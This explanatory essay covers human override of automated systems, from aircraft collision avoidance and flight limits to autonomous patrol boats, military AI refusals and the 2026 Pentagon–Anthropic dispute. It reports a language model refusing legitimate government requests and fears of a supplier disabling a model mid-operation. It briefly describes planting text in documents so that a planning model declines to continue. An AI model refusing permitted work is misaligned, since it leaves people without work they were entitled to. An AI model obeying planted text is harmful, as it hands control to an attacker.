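Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which has traditionally relied on the pilots to carry out any avoidance manoeuvre. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a warning at 48 seconds and a *resolution advisory* at 35. Despite its name, the advisory is a command, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres.

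On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet carrying two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One Swiss controller was handling the whole area from two workstations ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. It had also disabled the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger called three times without getting through.

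The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the sequence. At 21:34:49 the Swiss controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order, then told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. TCAS issued further commands for the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS's first commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

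Neither crew broke its own rules. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual followed clear US guidance to obey TCAS. The TCAS pilot guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. If both crews had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level, because the controller hadn't told its crew to change altitude, and if both had put TCAS first, the Tupolev would have climbed. They collided because the crews followed different rules, so agreeing on a rule mattered at least as much as which rule it was.

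There were still good reasons to choose TCAS. The German investigators argued that it issues a command only after other protections, including the controller, have failed or proved too weak. Checking the command with the controller uses up the time needed to obey it. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators also stressed that the system's design allows only one procedure after a command, which is to follow it. The computers coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, and a pilot who improvises undermines the maneuver that the other pilot is relying on.

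A warning had come 17 months before the Überlingen collision. A controller's instruction contradicted the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, and two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people passed about 35 feet apart (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). International rules did not specify which to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed them in November 2003 to give TCAS priority, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Pilots must now obey TCAS at once, even if it contradicts a controller, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from the Swiss regulator, FOCA. The airline association IATA allows one exception, when obeying would itself endanger the aircraft.

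### Do pilots obey?

A rule about who has the last word works only if people follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) judged pilots' responses to TCAS commands in two ways, using a year of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. The study examined 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds, leaving out a group it could not score.

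| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Too strong | 5% | 4% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what the command requires. The lenient one allows the pilot five seconds to react and then a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot gets a command to level off. After eight seconds, a pilot who did exactly what the designers expected would still be climbing at

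$$2100 - 3 \times 483 \approx 650 \text{ feet per minute}.$$

The strict method can mark this as flying the wrong way. Most of the "opposite" responses were late level-offs like this, so the 34% figure is alarming mainly because of how the method classifies responses.

Even by the lenient method, pilots followed only about 30% of commands to climb and 34% of commands to descend, the ones that require a real change of path. In a small set of close encounters, aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when pilots followed a command to descend, and 250 feet apart when they did not respond.

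EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey in which 3,800 pilots reported not following 15% of commands. The main reason they gave was that they could see the other aircraft. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see other traffic in time. Some of the pilots who didn't comply there were probably slow to respond.

About two-thirds of the commands in the radar data were to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying at the next one. The crew already intends to stop there, but TCAS projects the current path without accounting for that plan, so these commands are close to false alarms. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes software that has reduced their number by slowing the climb or descent earlier when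 traffic is nearby. The patrol boat could likewise slow down at the first weak echo, which might spare its operator a dispute about whether to stop.

Another solution is to let the autopilot carry out the TCAS command, so that pilots no longer have to act to obey it, only to disobey it. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European research programme SESAR, recommended this because pilots' imperfect responses reduce the system's benefits. Airbus offers it, and crews can take over manually at any time. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by Airbus's two largest aircraft types, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of commands.

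Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully with collision-avoidance commands in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance. An automatic response also raised full compliance overall, but aircraft complied for much less of the time when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because climbing towards an approaching aircraft's altitude looks wrong. If so, even a good default is least effective when the machine's choice looks most like a mistake.

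### Limits a pilot cannot exceed

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far the flight computers should restrict a pilot who is flying by hand. In normal conditions, a modern Airbus will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however hard the pilot moves the sidestick. These are *hard limits*. Boeing's 777 has *soft limits*. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome this by pushing harder.

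The case for hard limits is strongest in an emergency close to the ground. With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get almost all the lift the wings can provide, without worrying about a stall. With soft limits, the same pilot has to judge by feel how hard to pull, and a startled pilot is more likely to pull too hard than to judge it precisely.

Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but left nearly everyone on board uninjured. An aircraft limited to 2.5 g might not have levelled off as soon. Supporters of hard limits can answer that a computer would have stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Both arguments may be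 right, since a limit can prevent many upsets and still make it harder to recover from one that does happen.

A hard limit also depends on accurate measurements. On Qantas flight 72, false readings caused the protective software to lower the nose. Letting pilots oppose the software is not a complete answer either, because MCAS on the 737 MAX kept reactivating after pilots countered it.

A hard limit is justified only if the machine is almost certainly right in every situation it will meet. A soft limit requires less confidence in the machine because the pilot can still override it with a deliberate action. The patrol boat's obstacle rule is wrong in 72% of stops, far too often for a hard limit, but a soft limit might require the operator to hold down a key to continue.

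### Which refusals may a person override?

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the answer depend on why the system refused. The first two columns below follow their scheme, and the third applies it to the patrol boat.

| Reason for refusing | May the user override? | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The engine has seized |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A passenger accepts a rough crossing |
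| Danger to others | No | A diver is near the propeller |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | A net may foul the propeller |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The order breaks a harbour speed limit |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another boat already has the task |

People can accept a risk to themselves, but a worker standing beside a robot has not agreed to be in danger because its user is in a hurry. That is a sound reason to treat risk to users differently from risk to bystanders. The paper is less consistent about risk to the user. Its summary allows an override whenever the only danger is to the user, but its discussion of examples says the user should have no choice when a guide dog refuses to cross, because obeying would cause serious harm.

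Overrides would go through two channels. In the first, the machine gives its reasons. For an impossible task, it reports what it tried and what happened. For a safety refusal, it provides a safety analysis, and for a legal or ethical refusal, it names the rule and its purpose. In the second channel, the user proves they have the authority to override and accepts liability for the result. An override on legal or ethical grounds also requires a structured dialogue, so that the user understands which rule they are about to break.

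The first difficulty for the patrol boat is that the category may be unknown. The operator may override in an emergency if the sonar contact is a net, which endangers the boat, but not if it is a diver. The scheme has no row for a 28% chance of an obstacle and a much smaller chance that the obstacle is a person. Designers would have to set a probability above which the stricter row applies, and to choose it they would have to weigh the consequences numerically, which the table seemed to let them avoid.

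Remote control also removes the risk that a person may most freely accept, the risk to themselves, because an operator on shore is never in danger from the boat. The boat probably belongs to a navy, so the operator needs permission to accept even the risk of damage to it. Slavkovik and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whose machine it is to damage.

### When danger to others is the purpose

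The scheme is much harder to apply to weapons. Suppose an armed drone refuses to fire on a vehicle because its camera shows someone standing next to the vehicle. Every strike endangers people other than the operator, so a literal reading of the scheme would let the drone refuse every strike, and the operator could never override it.

Changing the rule to count only people who are not lawful targets would leave a problem, because the drone and its operator may disagree about who is a lawful target. The rule would then give the last word to whichever of them classified the person. A computer's classification can be wrong, as when the computer in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado classified the allied jet as a missile.

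Under the row on illegality, however, the operator may override the same refusal by accepting liability if the software labels it a legal objection. That seems reasonable for the case Slavkovik and colleagues had in mind, an illegal U-turn on an empty street. In a strike, the same fact usually makes the action both dangerous and illegal, so the outcome would depend on which label a programmer chose. Accepting liability also doesn't protect the person beside the vehicle or make an unlawful order lawful.

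A better starting point for weapons is to let one person stop an attack with one quick action, but make it slow to force an attack that the system has refused. Forcing one might require a second person and a look at the image that caused the refusal. The two are treated differently because a mistaken strike can't be undone, while a cancelled one can often be tried again. This rule needs exceptions. When a battery is defending a base against missiles, holding fire can also kill people, and there might not be time for a second person to approve.

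### Who holds the stop, and what it does

In the harbour accident, the captain who was towing a drone boat had no way to stop it. The people nearest to a machine often see the danger first, so they need at least a way to stop it. But if anybody can send the stop signal, an enemy can use it too. One solution is to give every towing crew a short-range stop control in harbour and to accept only encrypted commands at sea.

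When several people can intervene, the boat needs a rule for conflicting commands. The Überlingen collision shows the danger of leaving that rule to each crew's manual. For an unarmed boat, a simple rule would be that anyone with a control can stop it, but only the operator can restart it. Before the engines start, everyone should know whether this rule applies.

The stop should also reach the engine by a path that does not depend on the software it is meant to override. When the Navy's drone boats rejected their inputs and idled, any recall command that went through the same software was useless. An independent circuit can fail too, so crews have to test it, preferably on every trip.

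Designers must then decide what "stop" means. Cutting the patrol boat's engine leaves it drifting. In a current of one metre a second, with the bank 60 metres away, it has a minute before it runs aground. Holding position avoids this but needs a working engine and a reliable position, so it is a poor choice if the fault lies in the navigation. Dropping an anchor needs neither, though it can block the channel. The boat might therefore need all three, with a rule for choosing among them:

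1. Hold position if the engine and at least two independent position sources are working.
2. Otherwise, anchor if the water is shallow enough.
3. If neither is possible, cut the engine, show warning lights and tell nearby vessels.

An aircraft needs a different safe state, and in one emergency the safe response was to finish the flight. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) describes how a system called Autoland took over and landed a twin-engine plane in Colorado after its pilots reported losing cabin pressure. This was the system's first landing in a real emergency.

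### When the link is lost

If the link fails, the last word belongs to whoever chose the fail-safe before the mission, even if the situation has changed since.

The boat first needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. If the signal often drops for 20 seconds behind headlands, a 10-second timer will send the boat home several times a day. A five-minute timer avoids this, but at 4 metres a second the boat can travel 1.2 kilometres with nobody able to stop it. A better design responds in stages. The boat might slow down after 10 seconds, hold position after 30, and leave for a preset meeting point after five minutes. Each stage should be easy to reverse if the link returns.

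A predictable response to losing contact helps others stay out of the way, so operators of large drones file their lost-link routes with air traffic controllers. But if an autonomous boat always goes home when it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer can send it home and follow it there. Varying where it goes reduces this risk but makes the boat harder for its own side to find. Losing the link should normally cancel a weapon's unused permission to attack, because nobody can then correct a mistake.

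A weak link can also deliver orders after the situation has changed. If the operator sends "continue" and the message arrives 40 seconds late, after a fishing boat has entered the channel, the autonomous boat should ignore it. Every override should carry the time it was sent, an expiry time and the number of the contact it refers to, and the autonomous boat should confirm that it has received the order before the operator relies on it.

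### How long a person needs to take control

Research on automated cars offers the best measurements of handovers. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. Regaining steady steering can take longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover.

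The operator of a patrol boat would probably need longer than a driver, who can see the road and feel the car move. Suppose the operator takes 6 seconds and the link adds 2. A boat moving at 4 metres a second travels 32 metres before the first command takes effect. If the operator takes 25 seconds, it travels 108 metres. The suspected net was 40 metres ahead, so the boat should stop before handing over. Most aircraft can't stop, and the Air France crew had to take control the moment the autopilot disconnected. A machine that can't stop should keep flying until a person confirms that they have control, unless the fault makes that dangerous.

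Trained pilots who are already at the controls respond to TCAS within five seconds only about half the time. This is another reason not to make safety depend on an operator on shore reacting that fast.

Some steps in the handover are easy to get wrong. The operator asks for control, and the boat reports its mode, speed and rudder angle. Before the transfer, the console should match its controls to those values. Otherwise, if the throttle lever is fully forward, the boat will lurch ahead when the operator takes over. The boat then confirms who has control, and every other console shows that person's name.

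The boat should never be able to block the stop control, but it could be allowed to refuse a handover in some cases. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a driverless car might refuse to let people drive at night if too many had crashed after taking over in the dark. A boat might similarly refuse manual steering in a narrow channel when the link has a two-second delay, but a faulty boat could then keep control because of its own faulty judgement. It would be safer for the boat to warn the operator about the delay and offer to hold position, and to refuse manual control only where trials have shown that people reliably do worse.

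The override also needs a limit. When the operator orders the boat past a false echo, the order should dismiss only that contact, for that passage, and leave the boat free to stop for anything else. If the obstacle rule stays fully active, the boat will stop again a metre later, and the operator will have to keep countering it, as the Lion Air pilots did with MCAS. If the override switches the rule off altogether, the boat will ignore the next obstacle, which may be real.

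## Who decides what a military system may refuse?

A navy can decide for itself who may stop an unarmed patrol boat and who may restart it. If the boat carries a gun or runs on software that a private company trained, others also have a say in what it may refuse, including the officials who approve weapons, the company that supplied the software and, since 2026, the federal courts.

### What the rules require

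The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. According to CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Leaving the word undefined helps one rule cover both a missile battery with a minute to fire and a drone that can circle for hours, but it gives an operator little help when a system refuses an order or deviates from it.

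The directive also requires a weapon's display to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system and understand its limits, including under enemy interference. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An armed boat that rejected every command, as the Navy's drone boats did in May 2025, would probably not meet that standard.

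The directive requires a weapon to break off or ask the operator when it cannot complete an engagement as intended, but does not require it to refuse unlawful orders. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon are responsible for following the law of war. A weapon that refused every order would be very safe but useless, so the directive also makes clear that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

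Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery would probably qualify for one of these exemptions, even though Patriots have killed allied aircrew. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

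The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. An unarmed patrol boat that used AI would therefore come under it but not under the American directive. The publication requires clear human responsibility for each system and a defined means of control throughout the system's life, and senior officers in each part of the ministry oversee compliance. British policy on weapons that select and attack targets calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

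### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order limited what suppliers could forbid, but it did not change what the directive requires of weapons.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, was already negotiating over such a term. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use, the company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

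Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Better test results could remove that objection, but not the company's objection to mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate.

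Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who should set the limits than about any planned operation. They also had different knowledge, Anthropic about how its models tended to fail and the Pentagon about what it needed them to do.

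Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried about losing a model in the middle of an operation. In a 2 March memo, he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour while troops were fighting. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

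On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude its products, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

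### Declining, cutting off and forbidding

A model can decline a request, a supplier can cut off service, and a contract can forbid a use. An operator would discover each at a different time and need a different remedy, though people arguing about Anthropic often treated them as one problem.

| | The model declines a request | The supplier cuts off service | The contract forbids a use |
|---|---|---|---|
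| What stops the work | Behaviour that the developer trained into the model | The supplier withdraws or changes the software | People decide to respect the terms |
| When the operator finds out | In the middle of a task | When the service stops | Before the mission, if somebody has checked |
| What the California court found about Claude | A commercial version refused some requests from a health agency | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model on Pentagon systems | Anthropic cannot enforce the military terms through software |
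| How to prepare | Test realistic requests and keep another tool ready | Keep a copy that runs without the supplier | Settle doubtful uses in advance |

AI models sometimes decline government requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. A federal appeals court ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), confirms that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.

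Changing suppliers would not remove this risk, because a rival model with no contractual limits could still refuse a soldier's question for containing the word "hostile". Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

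The evidence for a sudden shutdown is much weaker. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Updating it requires replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. A sudden shutdown would be a more realistic danger for a model running on the supplier's own servers.

The appeals court answered that the Pentagon will need newer models, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. That concern is reasonable, but it is a slower problem than the one in Michael's memo. The Pentagon can reject a new version before using it in an operation. However, testers cannot try every request, so an approved model may still decline something important at a bad moment.

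A contractual limit affects an operation only if people follow it. If a commander had to call Anthropic for an exception during a mission, the wait could be as harmful as a refusal by the model. The software would not stop a commander who went ahead without calling. It makes sense to argue about such a limit before anybody depends on the model.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin set that label aside on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

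The law at issue in Washington is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld that label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives did not matter, only what it did to Claude. He cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

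Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover subversive and deceptive acts but not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive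 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts decided whether the government could treat a supplier that limits how its technology is used as a security risk. Neither had to decide whether a military system should be able to refuse an order. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose another supplier, but Henderson warned that a replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a security risk too. That supplier might also hesitate to say what its model does badly, which operators need to know.

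### Should a machine refuse an unlawful order?

An "any lawful use" term does not cover unlawful uses. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Under US military law, obeying an order is no defence if the soldier knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Suppose the patrol boat now carries a gun, and its operator orders it to fire on four people clinging to a capsized skiff.

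Supporters of a built-in refusal can point out that a massacre has usually needed many participants, any of whom might refuse. A commander with a fleet of obedient machines needs far fewer people, and machines that can refuse would take the place of some of those who might have done so. Soldiers may also carry out a terrible order because they fear their superiors or are angry about a friend's death, feelings that a machine does not have.

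The boat might also misjudge what is happening. "Manifestly" depends on what an ordinary person would understand from the scene, and a camera may miss something important. For example, people in the water lose their protection if they keep fighting, but the software may mistake a weapon for wreckage.

An enemy who learns what triggers a refusal can fake the trigger, for example by painting red crosses on boats full of ammunition. That would be a crime, but it might work. If a language model is planning the attack, an enemy could make it decline to continue by planting text in a document that is likely to be captured.

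Critics also fear that a developer's values will displace a commander's judgement. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. People who respect the law can disagree about particular cases, and a company that trained its own answer into a weapon would decide for them. This is a stronger objection to letting suppliers write the rules than to refusal itself. A navy's lawyers could write a short list of prohibited attacks, and its commanders could inspect the list before the boat sailed.

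Errors would matter even with a good list. Suppose that one in 10,000 orders to fire is manifestly unlawful, and that the boat objects to 90% of those and to 1% of lawful orders. Out of 10,000 orders, it would object to an average of 0.9 unlawful ones and about 100 lawful ones, so about one objection in 112 would be correct. If each objection blocked the attack for good, the rule would be worth having only if carrying out an unlawful attack were more than about 111 times as bad as losing a lawful one. That may be true when the lawful target is a supply boat, but not when the target is about to sink a crowded ship.

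The boat could instead object, record its reasons and refer the order upward. Suppose that a referral delays the attack by a minute, that this delay does one-hundredth of the harm of losing the attack altogether, and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Referral would then be worthwhile if an unlawful attack were only about 1.1 times as bad as a lost lawful one. The process might work like this:

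1. The boat holds fire and shows the relevant fact, such as "Four people in water. No weapon seen."
2. The operator cancels the order or gives a reason for continuing.
3. If the operator continues, the order goes to a named officer who did not issue it and can consult a lawyer.
4. The system saves the images, the reasons and the time of each decision.

If nobody answers, the boat should not fire, except in defence against an incoming missile.

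A reviewer who sees more than a hundred mistaken objections for every correct one may start approving orders without checking them. That is a reason to limit objections to a few recognisable situations, such as shipwreck or surrender. Referral also fails if the reviewing officer supports the unlawful order, the case where a final refusal would help most. Sending a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command would at least make the order harder to hide.

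The review should stay within government. Under the arrangement Michael described, the Pentagon would have referred exceptions to Anthropic, which has no military authority and cannot see the operation. Anthropic could help by explaining beforehand how its model tends to fail, but it would be badly placed to approve an attack.

### Who answers for the result?

Suppose the operator overrides the boat's objection and the four people die. The warning makes it hard for the operator to claim ignorance. But if the screen showed only "Engagement denied", the people who designed and approved that display share responsibility for what the operator did not know. A commander who had pressed operators to clear objections quickly would also be accountable for that pressure. Under international law, commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them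 and failed to prevent them.

An inquiry should judge the operator's decision by the evidence available at the time. On the urgent delivery, the operator was right to override the unarmed boat given a 28% chance of an obstacle, and would still have been right if the boat had hit a net. The same principle applies to a gun, but overriding one requires much stronger evidence because of the possible harm.

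Now suppose the boat refuses to fire on a skiff full of explosives because its software mistakes a row of fenders for people. The operator accepts the refusal, and the skiff hits a ship. The operator has not committed a war crime by holding fire, but may still have been negligent if another camera clearly showed the fenders and the operator had time to check it. Otherwise, an inquiry should focus on the people who chose the rule, tested the software and approved the boat.

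A supplier that hid a known fault should be held responsible for it. A clear warning strengthens the supplier's defence and weakens that of a customer who ignored it. After Anthropic's objections, a commander who used Claude to select and attack targets without human involvement could hardly claim not to have been warned that it might be unreliable.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An operator with eight seconds and a vague message is a likely candidate. To avoid this, investigators need the boat's full record of its sensor data, modes and screens, along with:

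- the order as the operator sent it, its time of arrival, and any pressure from superiors
- the software version and the rule that produced the refusal
- who overrode or accepted the refusal, how long they took, and why
- the system's earlier refusals, and how many proved to be correct

With a language model, they also need the exact wording of the request, any hidden instructions sent with it, and the model's full answer, because a small change in wording can produce a refusal and the same request may produce different answers. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so only the Pentagon or its contractors could have kept such a record. The unit under investigation should not hold the only copy.

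A record of one conversation might have helped in the Anthropic dispute. The government's file did not show whether the executive who asked about the military operation was worried about Claude's ability, the law, morality or something else. Michael nevertheless cited the question as a reason to exclude the company.

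## How can operators be trained to override and defer well?

A course could meet the Pentagon's training requirement by teaching operators how to respond to every fault in the manual, yet leave them unprepared when the machine stops for a reason the manual doesn't cover. Airlines have struggled with this problem for years, and most of the evidence on training comes from them.

### Why standard drills fall short

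In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced a stall, a sudden wind shift and an engine failure. When these emergencies happened as they do in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They responded more slowly, and their actions varied more from pilot to pilot.

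The pilots knew the right responses, because they had just given them, but the usual drill had not taught them to recognize the problem. A pilot who expects an engine to fail at a particular moment never has to work out that the engine is the problem, and Geven argued that people have to learn this skill like any other. Similarly, an instructor who announces "false obstacle report" and watches a trainee press "continue" has taught the trainee where the key is, but not how to recognize a false report. The perfect scores are also a concern, because a routine check that everyone passes can't identify the pilots who would cope badly with a real emergency.

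More drills would not solve this. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that a checklist pairs each condition with a response, but advanced aircraft can now get into more states than anyone can list. They want crews to learn to adapt instead, though they concede that adaptability is hard to teach and measure.

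### Practising without knowing what comes next

Researchers in the Netherlands tested a more specific remedy, unpredictable and varied practice, on 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all, in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated each kind of run before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures alternated in kind and came at different moments, on different sides and in different winds. Their instructors explained each problem only after the pilot had met it.

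All the pilots then took off from another airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with both faults, but had not practised the landing. At low speed, a strong engine on one side can roll the aircraft over, so the pilots had to work out that they should land fast or with little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four lost control in the air and four came down elsewhere. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

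The researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders, in which the airspeed display drifted from the true speed. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The varied runs therefore seem to have taught pilots how thrust, speed and control interact, rather than how to handle surprises in general. A patrol-boat course should vary the things that make that boat depart from its orders, such as banks, modes, weed and radio dropouts, because general practice at being surprised may add little.

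The experiment was small, and the pilots were tested on the same day they practised, but the difference in landings was large. The pilots with varied practice were slower to identify the failures during practice, so a training manager who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have picked the worse one.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it go wrong. Twenty-three engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it then handled all ten practice faults correctly; for the rest, it raised no alarm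 for two of the ten.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Behaviour in the test | Students with a warning only | Students who had also seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
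| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone did very little. After a single real miss during the test, the warned students had learned almost as much as the others had in training. But seeing the aid miss faults did not make students question the diagnoses it did give. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that had the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

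On the patrol boat, a net that the sonar misses corresponds to the aid's silence, and a refusal over a false echo corresponds to a wrong diagnosis. Operators who have trained on only one of these errors will probably remain easily fooled by the other. More checking would not have helped about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis. They had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, but they needed practice in drawing the conclusion from those readings.

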